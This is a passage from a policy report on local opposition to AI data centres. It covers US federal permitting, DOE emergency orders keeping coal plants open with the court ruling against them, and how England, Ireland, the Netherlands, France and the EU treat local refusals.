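The 8% figure is only a rough guide, because the two groups keep different lists and a project delayed in both quarters might be counted twice. Many of the planned data centres will also never open for reasons unrelated to opposition. Still, 8% in half a year is enough for investors to notice, though most of that figure reflects delays.

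Construction has kept growing despite the opposition. US investment in data centres was 22% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Industrial Info Resources. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data centre construction in the first half of the year, according to figures from the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Yet almost 40 local governments in Georgia had approved some kind of moratorium, according to a Georgia Tech count cited in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Developers there were probably finishing projects started earlier, so the moratoriums may affect construction more in 2027 and 2028.

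### Where do refused projects go?

Totals of blocked investment may count the same project more than once, because a developer refused in one town can propose the project in another. If two towns refuse the same $5 billion data centre and a third accepts it, adding up the refusals gives $10 billion of blocked investment, even though the company builds everything it planned.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of where refused projects went. The AI Now Institute, which supports a federal moratorium, warns that developers may respond to a state or local ban by moving to an adjacent state with weaker protections. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measurement. Individual cases point in different directions:

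| Project | What opponents achieved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | The board refused to rezone | The developer built there after a settlement |
| Project Blue, near Tucson | The city refused to annex the site | The developer switched to a design that uses less water |
| QTS, near Manassas | Protests and lawsuits | QTS abandoned the project |
| Vantage, Aurora | Objections from nearby neighbourhoods | Vantage abandoned the site |

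Aurora's case shows why relocation is hard to track. In mid-November the council was preparing to vote on a rule about relocating Trident, a disputed data centre project, but nobody had decided to move it, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026). If a developer gives up a site and its customer later rents space in another state, the new data centre may have a different name, owner and size, so a list of cancelled projects would not connect the two.

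A better method would be to record how much computing capacity a company had planned at the refused site, then check whether and when it added the same amount elsewhere. Without that, estimates of how local refusals affect the national total are mostly guesswork. The effect on the town is much clearer. If the data centre moves 50 miles away, the neighbours no longer have to live beside it and the town loses the tax revenue, but their electricity bills may still rise because both places are on the same grid.

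## What can Washington do to speed construction?

The president cannot overrule a town that refuses a data centre. But the federal government can speed construction where it issues a permit, lends money, owns the land or controls whether a power plant closes. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has tried all four approaches. The clearest result so far is that federal orders have kept seven old power plants open past their retirement dates. A federal appeals court has ruled that the first of those orders was illegal.

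### Executive Order 14318

Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, covers data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, according to the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It also covers things they depend on, such as power lines, gas pipelines, turbines and chip factories, if the sponsor commits at least $500 million or the project adds more than 100 MW of demand. Four cabinet secretaries can add smaller supporting projects, but a data centre below 100 MW does not qualify.

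| Tool | What the order does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | Has agencies find or create exemptions | Only federal decisions need this review |
| Finance | Starts a programme of loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements | Congress must provide the money |
| Deadlines | Lets a federal council publish permit schedules and speed them up | No use to a project without federal permits |
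| Pollution rules | Tells the Environmental Protection Agency to speed permits and find polluted industrial land for reuse | States issue most of the permits |
| Wetlands and wildlife | Has the Army Corps of Engineers review its standing permits, and wildlife agencies assess ten years of common building work at once | Matters only near protected waters or species |
| Land | Opens federal and military sites | Few developers need federal land |

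The exemptions are from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal decisions. A "categorical exclusion" lets an agency skip the detailed study for a type of action that normally does little harm. The order also creates a presumption that federal financing needs no study if it covers less than half of a project's cost. The government could therefore lend almost $3.5 billion to a $7 billion campus like Saline Township's without a study.

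These changes would have saved little time in Saline, where the state issued the wetlands permit. Even where the Army Corps issues the permit, the gain can be small. In January 2026 the Corps named data centres in its standing permit for commercial buildings, but that permit lets a project destroy no more than half an acre of wetland or stream.

### Data centres on federal land

Washington has the most control on land it owns, because a county generally cannot use zoning to block what the federal government does there. A private tenant may still need state air and water permits, and it needs electricity as much as any other developer.

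In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites from its nuclear programme for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. By October it had invited proposals for all of them except Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). On 20 July 2026 the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a proposed 1 GW data centre with its own power source (NNSA, 2026).

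A year after the order, Amentum had won the right to negotiate at Savannah River but not yet to build. Saline's developer began construction about two months after its rezoning request was refused. The comparison overstates the advantage of private land, because the Saline site already had power lines with spare capacity, but it suggests that avoiding the zoning board does not make a project quick.

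The order also lets the Defense Secretary lease land on military bases. In October 2025 the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres at five bases. One of them, Davis-Monthan, is in Tucson, where the city council had refused to annex Project Blue two months earlier. A data centre on the base would not need a rezoning vote, so its neighbours would have to object through a federal environmental review or their members of Congress. If the project qualified for an exemption, there might be no review. The city would still have some influence if the design needed city water.

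### Keeping old power plants open

The administration has made much heavier use of its emergency powers over electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency, such as a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of generation. By April 2026 the Energy Department had issued 43 orders and extensions in less than a year, according to the trade magazine POWER. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* lists some that dealt with heatwaves and winter storms. Others stopped plants from closing, and POWER reports that grid operators had not asked for those.

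The first of these concerned J.H. Campbell, a 1,420 MW coal plant in West Olive, Michigan. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025. Eight days earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay available for 90 days. He has renewed the order each time it expired. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that the seventh order came on 13 November 2026.

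Wright has done the same for two plants in Indiana and one each in Pennsylvania, Washington, Colorado and Florida. The first six plants have a combined capacity of about 4,300 MW, and all but one burn coal, according to Utility Dive. The Florida plant, Stanton, adds nearly 465 MW. Its latest order runs until 28 February 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

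The administration argues that the needs of AI data centres, combined with coal closures, create a national energy emergency, WKAR (2026) reported. The orders themselves give more reasons. In *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), the Department of Energy's August order for Campbell, Wright cites a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards. NERC forecast a high risk of shortages in Campbell's region over five years and attributed it to both new data centres and plant closures. Wright also cites severe weather, earlier closures and delays in building new plants.

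Some of that evidence is weak support for an emergency. NERC's winter assessment rated the region's risk as normal for 2026 and elevated only for 2027. A shortage several years away may be a good reason to build power plants, but it is a weaker reason for a 90-day emergency order.

Wright has better practical arguments. A closed coal plant is hard to reopen once its workers have left and its permits have lapsed. Even the region's fast-track process for new plants will not deliver any for at least three years. During a severe storm in January 2026, the regional grid operator declared an emergency, and two units at one of the Indiana plants ran at more than 285 MW each day, Utility Dive reported. The 1,200 MW gas plant that Consumers Energy bought to replace Campbell already existed, so the purchase did not add to the country's total supply.

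The department also treats Campbell's steady output as a sign that the region needs it. From January to May 2026 the plant produced about 1.43 million megawatt-hours, compared with what it could have produced at full power:

1.43 million MWh ÷ (1,420 MW × 3,624 hours) ≈ 28%

This shows that Campbell was useful, but not that it was essential, because other plants might have run in its place. Earthjustice, whose lawyers challenged the order, says nobody needed Campbell's power at any point in the year. The plant was essential if customers would have lost power without it on the worst days, but neither argument shows whether they would have.

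### Who pays for the emergency orders

Keeping Campbell open cost $295 million between May 2025 and the end of June 2026, according to a figure from Michigan's attorney general that Jones (2026), in *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits DOE Emergency Power*, cites. Spread over the 395 days after the planned closure, that comes to:

$295 million ÷ (1,420 MW × 395 days) ≈ $526 per megawatt per day

PJM's latest capacity price, which many of its customers already resent, is $325. Campbell looks like an expensive source of spare capacity, though the comparison is rough because the plant is in a different region and also generated electricity.

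FERC allowed Consumers to spread the cost across 11 states and a Canadian province. Michigan is fighting that decision, arguing that if the orders are unlawful, charging customers for them is too (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2026).

IEEFA, a research institute critical of coal, estimated that the coal plants under emergency orders had cost customers at least $300 million extra by mid-May 2026. It estimated that this cost was rising by more than $30 million a month, which would bring the total to about $480 million by mid-November. According to the Sierra Club (2026), which opposes the orders, only Stanton's owner had not yet asked to recover its costs. Households are therefore helping to pay for plants that stay open partly because of data centres, while the White House promotes a pledge that data centres will cover their own costs.

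### What the court decided

On 11 September 2026 three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, unanimously struck down the first Campbell order (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*, 2026). The department had argued that the law expressly covers a sudden increase in demand. The judges held that the department must still show a genuine emergency and cannot use these powers to replace long-term planning by states and grid operators. They wrote that the department's reading of the law "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Earthjustice, *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants*, 2026).

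A group of states led by West Virginia asked the full DC Circuit to reconsider its Campbell coal plant decision "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The court has since rejected the Department of Energy's own attempt to overturn the decision, Howland (2026) reported on 8 December in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*.

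The Campbell plant is still open because the ruling covers only the order of May 2025. That order lasted 90 days, and the court took almost 16 months to strike it down. By then Wright had replaced it five times. Wright could lose every case and still keep the plant running for years, unless a judge blocks a new order as soon as it appears. But each loss makes the next order easier to challenge and strengthens Michigan's argument against passing the cost to customers.

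### Gas and nuclear, but not wind and solar

Old plants cannot support much growth. All seven together have about 4.8 GW of capacity, less than PJM's 6.8 GW shortfall for 2028/29. What the government does about new plants matters more.

Executive Order 14318 names equipment for gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" power. It does not name wind or solar. But federal support can't remove the main obstacle to gas, which is a shortage of turbines. The Department of Energy cites an S&P Global report that buyers wait one to seven years for a turbine, depending on the model.

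Nuclear power will take longer. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and that November the Energy Department lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power. But few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart, and a new one can easily take a decade to build.

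The administration has made wind and solar power harder to build. Under the 2025 tax law, projects that had not started construction by 4 July 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to receive the main federal tax credits. The Interior Department also began requiring its secretary's office to review many routine wind and solar permitting decisions. Officials object that these sources depend on the weather, which is a fair concern for a data centre that runs all night. But solar farms with batteries are often quicker to build than gas or nuclear plants, so it makes little sense to discourage them while declaring an energy emergency. BAAJA should help somewhat by speeding up permits for these projects.

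### What the White House has left to the states

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over them and directed advisers to draft a federal law to override them. The order targets rules about AI models and their use, such as disclosure requirements. It does not cover zoning, and it barred the advisers from proposing to override lawful state rules on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

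The White House kept that limit in the framework it sent to Congress in March 2026. It asked Congress to override many state AI laws but to leave states their zoning powers, including decisions about where AI infrastructure goes. Saline Township could still have voted no even if Congress had adopted the whole framework.

### What Congress would have to pass

To override local refusals, Congress would need a new law, and existing ones suggest three ways to write it:

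| Approach | Existing example | What it would mean for a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval | FERC approves interstate gas pipelines | A federal agency chooses or approves the site, and local zoning cannot stop it |
| Limits on refusals | The Telecommunications Act of 1996 restricts how towns can refuse mobile phone masts | The town decides, but within a reasonable time and with written reasons based on evidence |
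| Conditions on money | States lose some highway funds if they let people under 21 buy alcohol | States receive federal money if they restrict local refusals |

Congress has a good but untested argument that it can regulate data centres as interstate commerce, because they serve customers in many states. The Supreme Court expects Congress to use exceptionally clear language when it takes over a traditional state power such as land use, so a vague instruction to "promote AI infrastructure" would probably not be enough. Congress cannot order a township board to approve a data centre, but it can give developers a federal right to build that overrides the board's refusal. It can also seek approval without ordering it, by attaching conditions to federal money, but states can turn the money down, and courts can strike down conditions that leave states no real choice.

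The political obstacles are greater than the legal ones. In Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), Christian Britschgi compares data centres with housing, where state legislatures have often overruled towns that blocked new homes. Britschgi finds that states and towns are both cracking down on data centres, and expects little help from state pre-emption. West Virginia is an exception. Britschgi sees more support in Washington because of the AI race, and cites the 1996 act as a precedent. Yet a bill by Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would only reduce federal regulation of data centres that supply their own power.

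Some Republicans want to protect local governments' power to refuse data centres. In June 2026 Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania introduced a bill that would shield local governments from developers' lawsuits over such refusals and make federal tax incentives depend on a community benefits agreement, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026). Such a law might have let Saline's board stand by its refusal. By September, restrictions on data centres had strong support from both parties in Congress, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). The Democratic majorities elected in November make a federal override of local decisions less likely still.

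### Should Congress be able to overrule a town?

Supporters of an override can argue that there is a collective-action problem, in which many reasonable refusals add up to a national shortage. Congress has already accepted this reasoning for gas pipelines. Clear federal standards might also help towns, because a board that knew which reasons for refusal would hold up in court would be less afraid of a ruinous lawsuit.

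The comparison with pipelines is imperfect because a pipeline has to cross particular land to join two places, so one county along the route can block the whole project. A data centre usually has other possible sites, but most of them lack power. A federal right to build would leave many developers with an approved site but no electricity supply.

An override would also weaken residents' bargaining position. If Beale could have appealed to a federal agency when Tucson said no, it would have had much less reason to switch to a design that uses less water. Most Americans oppose having a data centre nearby, so federal approval over a town's objection could turn a local dispute into a national one.

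The case for a general federal override of local decisions is weak for now, because opponents have delayed far more investment than they have stopped. A narrower law, similar to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, would be easier to defend. It could require local governments to decide within a year and give written reasons, but only for developers that had offered the neighbours enforceable terms. Even that would conflict with many current moratoriums, and a small town without a planning department might need most of the year just to write its rules.

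## How do Britain, Ireland and the rest of Europe handle the same dispute?

In England, ministers can approve a data centre after the local council has refused it, and they have done so several times since 2024. In the United States, Congress would have to create that power. Ireland and the Netherlands have both limited data centres nationally, Ireland because its grid ran short of capacity and the Netherlands after a dispute over one site. France is using its nuclear electricity to attract developers.

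### Britain's reasons for building

Britain's Labour government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, two months after taking office. The designation mostly concerns protection against attacks and outages, and does not grant permission to build. In January 2025 the government endorsed every recommendation in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a report by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. One recommendation was to create "AI growth zones", according to Pinsent Masons' *Data centre development at the centre of UK AI plan*.

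British ministers present AI data centres as a way to depend less on other countries, whereas American leaders talk about beating China. The ministerial statement *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (UK Parliament, 2025) gives the aim as being "an AI maker, rather than an AI taker". HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) argues that Britain needs computing capacity at home in case of a global shortage, because AI is becoming part of the health service and defence. It puts the need at 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030.

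Britain has about 2 GW of data centres of all kinds, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). These data centres use around 2.5% of the country's electricity. The briefing forecasts that their consumption will quadruple by 2030, which would bring their share close to 10% if other demand stayed the same.

The local gains look much like those in rural America. Clark and colleagues call the number of jobs "relatively modest" and cite a £10 billion campus at Blyth, in north-east England, with 400 permanent jobs on site. That is £25 million per job, more than in Saline Township.

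### How ministers overrule a council

In England, the local council decides most planning applications. A developer whose application is refused can appeal to the government's planning inspectors, and the secretary of state responsible for planning can take over the appeal. The secretary of state can also "call in" an application and decide it in place of the council. Residents who oppose an approval cannot appeal and can only ask a court to find it unlawful.

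Labour put two refused data centres under review in its first month, according to Computer Weekly's *Government review of denied datacentre builds sees Iver project get green light*. It later approved both, and it has kept using these powers:

| Site | What happened locally | What ministers did |
|---|---|---|
| Court Lane, Iver | Council refused | Approved it in December 2024 |
| Abbots Langley, Hertfordshire | Council refused | Approved it in April 2025 |
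| Woodlands Park, Iver | Council refused | Approved it in July 2025, then admitted an error |
| Manor Farm, near Heathrow | The case went to appeal | Approved it in June 2026 |
| Brick Lane, London | Council refused | Took over the decision in June 2026 |
| Stewartby, Bedfordshire | Council lost the final decision | Took over the decision in September 2026 |

The source for the Manor Farm approval is the developer's announcement, Tritax Big Box REIT's *Statement re Manor Farm Data Centre*. The sources for the last two cases are Eichler (2026), *Ministers call in £500m Brick Lane data centre plan*, and Hutchinson (2026), *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council*.

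Ministers also influence councils before any appeal. National policy for England now requires councils to give "substantial weight" to the country's need for data centres. A council can still refuse, but it has to expect the developer to appeal and the government to judge the appeal by its own policy.

### The Iver case

The dispute over Woodlands Park in Buckinghamshire shows how much an override can achieve and where it can go wrong. The developer Greystoke wanted to build a 90 MW data centre on an old landfill in Iver, just west of London. The site is in the Green Belt, the ring of land around the capital where planning policy strictly limits building.

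In October 2023 Greystoke lost an appeal over an earlier version of its Iver data centre plan. In 2024 Buckinghamshire Council rejected a revised plan because of harm to the Green Belt, according to Structure Research's *Greystoke’s revised Iver data centre proposal rejected* (2024). Greystoke appealed again, and this time the new government took over the case.

On 9 July 2025 a minister approved the data centre on behalf of Angela Rayner, then the deputy prime minister. The minister accepted that the buildings would significantly harm the landscape but found that few people would see them from a distance, and gave significant weight to the need for data centres and the lack of other sites. FTB Chambers' *Third Green Belt Hyperscale Data Centre Approved by Secretary of State* (2025), an account from the chambers of Greystoke's barrister, adds that Rayner's department classed the landfill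 as "grey belt", a new category for Green Belt land that does little to stop towns from spreading. Greystoke therefore no longer had to prove "very special circumstances", the usual test for building on the Green Belt.

That August, the environmental charity Global Action Plan and Foxglove, a nonprofit that sues technology companies and governments, challenged the approval. They argued that the government had ignored the site's demand for electricity and water and had not properly considered its effect on the climate, according to Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over government approval of Buckinghamshire hyperscale data centre* (2025).

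The case depended on a narrower point, whether Woodlands Park needed a full environmental impact assessment. Officials must decide early on whether a large project is likely to have significant environmental effects, and if it is, the developer has to produce an assessment. They decided that Woodlands Park did not need one because Greystoke would take steps to reduce the harm. But the permission did not oblige Greystoke to take those steps, as the law firm Gowling WLG explains.

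In January 2026 the UK government admitted a "serious logical error" in approving the Woodlands data centre and agreed that the court should quash the approval (Foxglove's *UK Government admits “serious error” in forcing through hyperscale data centre* (2026)). Greystoke, the developer, continued to defend the approval, so the judge let the case proceed (Leigh Day's *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026)). In April Greystoke also conceded, and accepted that its environmental promises must be binding under a contract with the council (Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026)).

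Gowling WLG had thought it "almost certain" that ministers would refuse the data centre when they reconsidered it, but the campaigners did not seem to have stopped it. Oliver Hayes of Global Action Plan welcomed Greystoke's new commitments on renewable energy but complained that local people would still have to live beside the site. The campaigners gained promises that the council can enforce, unlike most company pledges. The council had objected mainly to the loss of Green Belt and got little of what it wanted.

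Foxglove calls the result a precedent. A concession does not bind judges in other cases, but because of this one, Gowling WLG now tells developers to assume that a hyperscale site needs a full assessment. The override did not save much time, since Greystoke was still settling terms nine months after the minister gave approval.

### Skipping the council altogether

Since January 2026, a developer in England can also ask the secretary of state to treat its data centre as a nationally significant infrastructure project, according to Tucker's *Data centres*, a guide from the law firm Burges Salmon. Major roads and power stations use the same system. Planning inspectors examine the project and a minister decides, so the council can comment on it but not vote on it.

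The government issued directions under this system for a campus in Dartford in July 2026 (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Data Centre Campus, New Barn Road, Dartford*, 2026) and for one in Norfolk on 4 December (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk*, 2026). A direction determines who will decide whether to approve the project, but does not itself approve it.

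Ministers do not yet have a final policy for judging these applications. They published a draft in October, and the public can comment until 8 January 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026).

The route covers only England. Scotland has its own planning system. In February 2026, Edinburgh's councillors refused a "green data centre" at South Gyle, although officials had recommended approval. Tucker reports that the plan did not meet the city's criteria for a genuinely green scheme.

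### Growth zones and the wait for electricity

By November 2026 the UK government had named five AI growth zones: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. The government's invitation, *AI Growth Zones*, required bidders to show a path to at least 500 MW. The zones get faster grid connections and cheaper power.

A data centre in Britain pays about four times as much for electricity as one in the United States, according to Social Market Foundation research cited by Clark and colleagues, and permission to connect to the grid can take years. The government's plan includes letting developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations instead of waiting for the network company (CMS, *AI Growth Zones*, 2025). This helps when a site lacks a local line, but it doesn't add capacity further up the network.

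The zones' investment figures deserve the same caution as Stargate's. In September 2025 ministers said that the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion. A freedom of information request by Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, showed that officials had estimated how much investment it would take to use all of the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the region had already approved ten large data centres six months before it became a zone, and that no more were planned. EuropeanPowell is a pseudonymous writer who advised on the campaign group's report. The zone may still get those data centres connected sooner, but crediting it with the whole £20 billion is misleading.

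The same research found that businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministers' meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. This helps explain why residents feel that ministers settled the matter before asking them, though it doesn't prove that the businesses got what they asked for.

### The Data Centre Covenant

Opposition in Britain grew during 2026. *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) reports that people in Bideford, Devon, protested in September against a proposed 850-acre AI data centre. Developers have proposed at least 6 GW of data centres in Scotland, where Action to Protect Rural Scotland coordinates campaigns against them. Global Action Plan wants a moratorium until the government has worked out how many data centres the country needs.

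The UK government responded with a Data Centre Covenant, announced with the October budget, which sets five tests on electricity bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. The tests are voluntary for most developers, but a "strategic" data centre that passes them gets help with its grid connection, and an "exceptionally strategic" one can run its own generators, such as gas turbines, while it waits for that connection. The growth minister said in November that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen (2026), in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

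Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland calls the covenant "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026). That is a little harsh, because a developer desperate for electricity has a strong reason to meet the covenant's tests. But some of the tests are easy. One asks new sites to use no more than 1.3 times as much electricity as their computers do. Epoch AI already assumes about 1.2 for Google and Amazon, and Germany's 2023 efficiency law set 1.2 as the limit for new data centres from July 2026.

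The promise of local money is also vague. Strategic developers must agree a "Local Benefit Plan" linked to the size of the project, but HM Treasury describes the sum only as "substantial". Councils could already negotiate payments as a condition of permission. In Hertsmere, north of London, one developer agreed to pay £2 million towards bus services, and the planning agreement at Cambois, near Blyth, includes training and a plan to use local suppliers (Jones Day (2025)). With a fixed amount per megawatt, residents would know what to expect before a developer arrived. The gas turbines are a bigger worry, because the trouble in Memphis started with a temporary plant beside a data centre.

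### Ireland ran short of grid before it ran short of permission

Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. That is almost nine times Britain's share. Most of Ireland's data centres are around Dublin, where the electricity network had little room for more.

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told the grid companies to judge each new data centre by its location, whether it could supply its own power and whether it could cut its demand in a shortage. EirGrid, which operates the transmission network, then indicated that it did not expect to connect any more data centres in the Dublin area until about 2028. No law banned new data centres there, but a company with land and planning permission could not get a grid connection.

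Local politicians had much less success. In 2022 councillors in South Dublin voted to ban new data centres in their development plan, but a government minister ordered them to remove the ban. A lack of power on the grid did stop new data centres, but only until more became available.

In December 2025 the regulator set the conditions under which new data centres can again connect to the grid. A large new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the grid capacity it requests. A 100 MW site would need 100 MW of plants or batteries that can be used when the system is short of power. Within six years, the data centre must also cover 80% of its yearly electricity use with additional renewable power produced in Ireland.

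PJM made a similar proposal, under which new data centres would bring their own power or accept supply cuts, but FERC rejected most of it. Ireland's regulator had an easier task because it did not have to share its authority with 13 states. Its policy should protect other customers from shortages, the most important concern on a small island grid. The policy is less reassuring on climate, because much of the matching capacity will probably burn gas and the renewable target applies only to the yearly total.

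Irish residents, unlike English ones, can appeal against a council's approval to the national planning commission, which reconsiders the whole case. This right has not always helped them. Both the council and the national planning body approved Art Data Centres' plan for six data halls on 145 acres outside Ennis, in County Clare. Objectors lost in the High Court, which also refused them leave to appeal in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *High Court green light for €1.6bn Ennis data centre* (2026). The judge said their proposed appeal rested on a "tendentious mischaracterisation" of the ruling.

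### Zeewolde and the Dutch limits

The Dutch government stepped in against a data centre that the municipal council of Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, had approved by 11 votes to 8 in December 2021. Meta, Facebook's parent company, wanted to build the country's largest data centre there, on 166 hectares (410 acres) of farmland.

Opponents asked why one American company should get so much of the country's farmland and green electricity, and national politicians soon took up the question. In February 2022 the government announced a nine-month halt on new hyperscale sites. In March a local party that opposed the project came first in Zeewolde's elections. Meta also needed land owned by the Dutch state, and members of parliament pressed ministers not to sell it. Meta paused its plans in March and gave them up in the summer.

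A permanent rule followed, and from 2024 Dutch municipalities could not allow a data centre that covers more than 10 hectares and needs 70 MW or more. The exceptions were Eemshaven and Middenmeer, two places in the north that already had hyperscale sites and good connections. This goes much further than anything in the United States, because a developer cannot try the next town. But the rule applies only to sites that meet both thresholds, and AI equipment is so dense that a company could fit well over 70 MW on 9 hectares.

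Opponents of the data centre in Zeewolde won nearly everything they asked for, but their success may be hard to repeat. They had a close council vote, an election three months later and a national government that owned part of the site, none of which residents of Iver had.

### France's offer

France exported a record 89 TWh more electricity than it imported in 2024, enough to run about a dozen 1 GW data centre campuses at 80% of capacity, and most of its power comes from nuclear plants. President Emmanuel Macron made this supply his pitch at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, joking that Americans might say "drill, baby, drill" but in France it was "plug, baby, plug".

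Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in AI at the summit and compared it to Stargate. For their populations the two are similar:

€109 billion ÷ 68 million people ≈ €1,600 per person

$500 billion ÷ 340 million people ≈ $1,500 per person

Nearly all the French money was to come from private and foreign investors, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investment company Brookfield. These sums were intentions, like the Stargate figures, and cover several years.

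The French government also tried to solve the developers' main problem by preparing sites in advance. It listed 35 places as suitable for data centres, and the grid operator, RTE, offered faster connections at a few very large ones. The state-owned power company, EDF, offered land beside its plants that was already connected to the grid. This is a better way to speed construction than overruling a council, because it deals with the electricity supply first. It can also lead developers to old industrial land, where fewer people will object. But France's power surplus is smaller than it looks, because electric heating pushes demand to its peak on the coldest evenings and some of the exported power already replaces gas and coal in neighbouring countries.

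French mayors issue most building permits, but a 2023 law on green industry lets the state have the local land-use plan changed and issue the permit itself for projects "of major national interest". In 2025 the National Assembly voted to open that status to large data centres. The biggest projects also go through a public consultation, in which residents can question the developer but cannot block the project.

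### What the European Union can do

The European Union (EU) can offer money and set standards, but it cannot approve a data centre or overrule a council, because its member states control land use.

In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. Companies and governments submitted these, so they are evidence of investors' interest but not of support from people living near the proposed sites.

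Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total. The world had the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so if each new chip were as powerful as one H100, the programme would add 2.5% to that. Newer chips are several times as powerful, but the world's total is also growing quickly. The gigafactories could give European researchers and companies a secure supply of computing, but they would not put Europe level with the United States.

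The EU's 2023 efficiency directive requires data centres whose computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year. Sites above 1 megawatt must reuse their waste heat unless that is technically or economically unfeasible. Most American states require nothing comparable. The Commission publishes the reported data mainly as national totals, though, so someone worried about a particular well or river may learn little from it. The directive sets no general cap on a data centre's electricity use.

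### Does a data centre at home make a country independent?

The sovereignty argument combines three aims. A country may want computers that keep working if foreign suppliers cut it off, control over who can read its data, or an AI industry of its own. A data centre may serve some of these aims much better than others.

A local data centre helps most with the first of these. If a war or an export ban made computing scarce, a government could more easily get priority at a site on its own territory. But the operator would still need American software updates and, eventually, new American chips.

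Control over data depends more on who owns the data centre than on where it is. A 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. In June 2025 French senators asked an executive of Microsoft France to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's agreement, and he said he could not. The same law applies to data that Microsoft or Amazon holds at a British or French campus.

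A country's AI companies can benefit from nearby computing capacity, but only if they can afford to rent it. Mistral, the leading French AI developer, has joined the French state's investment bank, an Abu Dhabi fund and Nvidia in a planned 1.4 GW campus near Paris. The campus makes a more convincing case for sovereignty than a site that mostly serves an American company's customers, though the chips and much of the money still come from abroad.

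So the argument supports some public or European-owned capacity for hospitals, defence and research, but it does not show that Britain needs 6 GW. A council could fairly ask who will own a proposed data centre and who has the right to use it in an emergency. The covenant's security test would be a good place to require an answer.

### Who can overrule a refusal, and what objectors gained

| Place | Who can overrule a local refusal | What objectors gained |
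|---|---|---|
| England | The secretary of state, or planning inspectors on appeal | Binding environmental promises at Woodlands Park |
| Scotland | Scottish ministers or their appeal officials | A refusal at South Gyle in February 2026 |
| Ireland | The national planning commission, on appeal | Nothing at Ennis; national rules now make new sites bring power |
| Netherlands | The national or provincial government, within the limits on hyperscale sites | The end of Meta's project and a near-national ban |
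| France | A court, or the state for projects of major national interest | A formal consultation on the largest projects |
| United States | Usually a state court; sometimes the state legislature | Withdrawn projects, moratoriums and better terms |

An English council has a weaker veto than an American township, but it also faces less financial risk. Saline Township's board settled within five weeks, partly because it feared a $50 million judgment. An English council that loses a planning appeal may have to pay the developer's legal costs if it behaved unreasonably, but it does not owe damages for the lost project. Buckinghamshire could therefore refuse the same site again and argue its case at a public inquiry.

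National authorities can also help objectors. Dutch ministers stopped hyperscale sites, and Ireland's regulator imposed terms that no single town could have negotiated. British ministers have mostly used their powers to approve data centres, so residents who want that to change have to persuade the government rather than the council. The consultation on England's draft policy is the most direct chance they have had to do so, because the final version will guide every decision under the national system.

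## How does the dispute run in Asia, the Gulf and Latin America?

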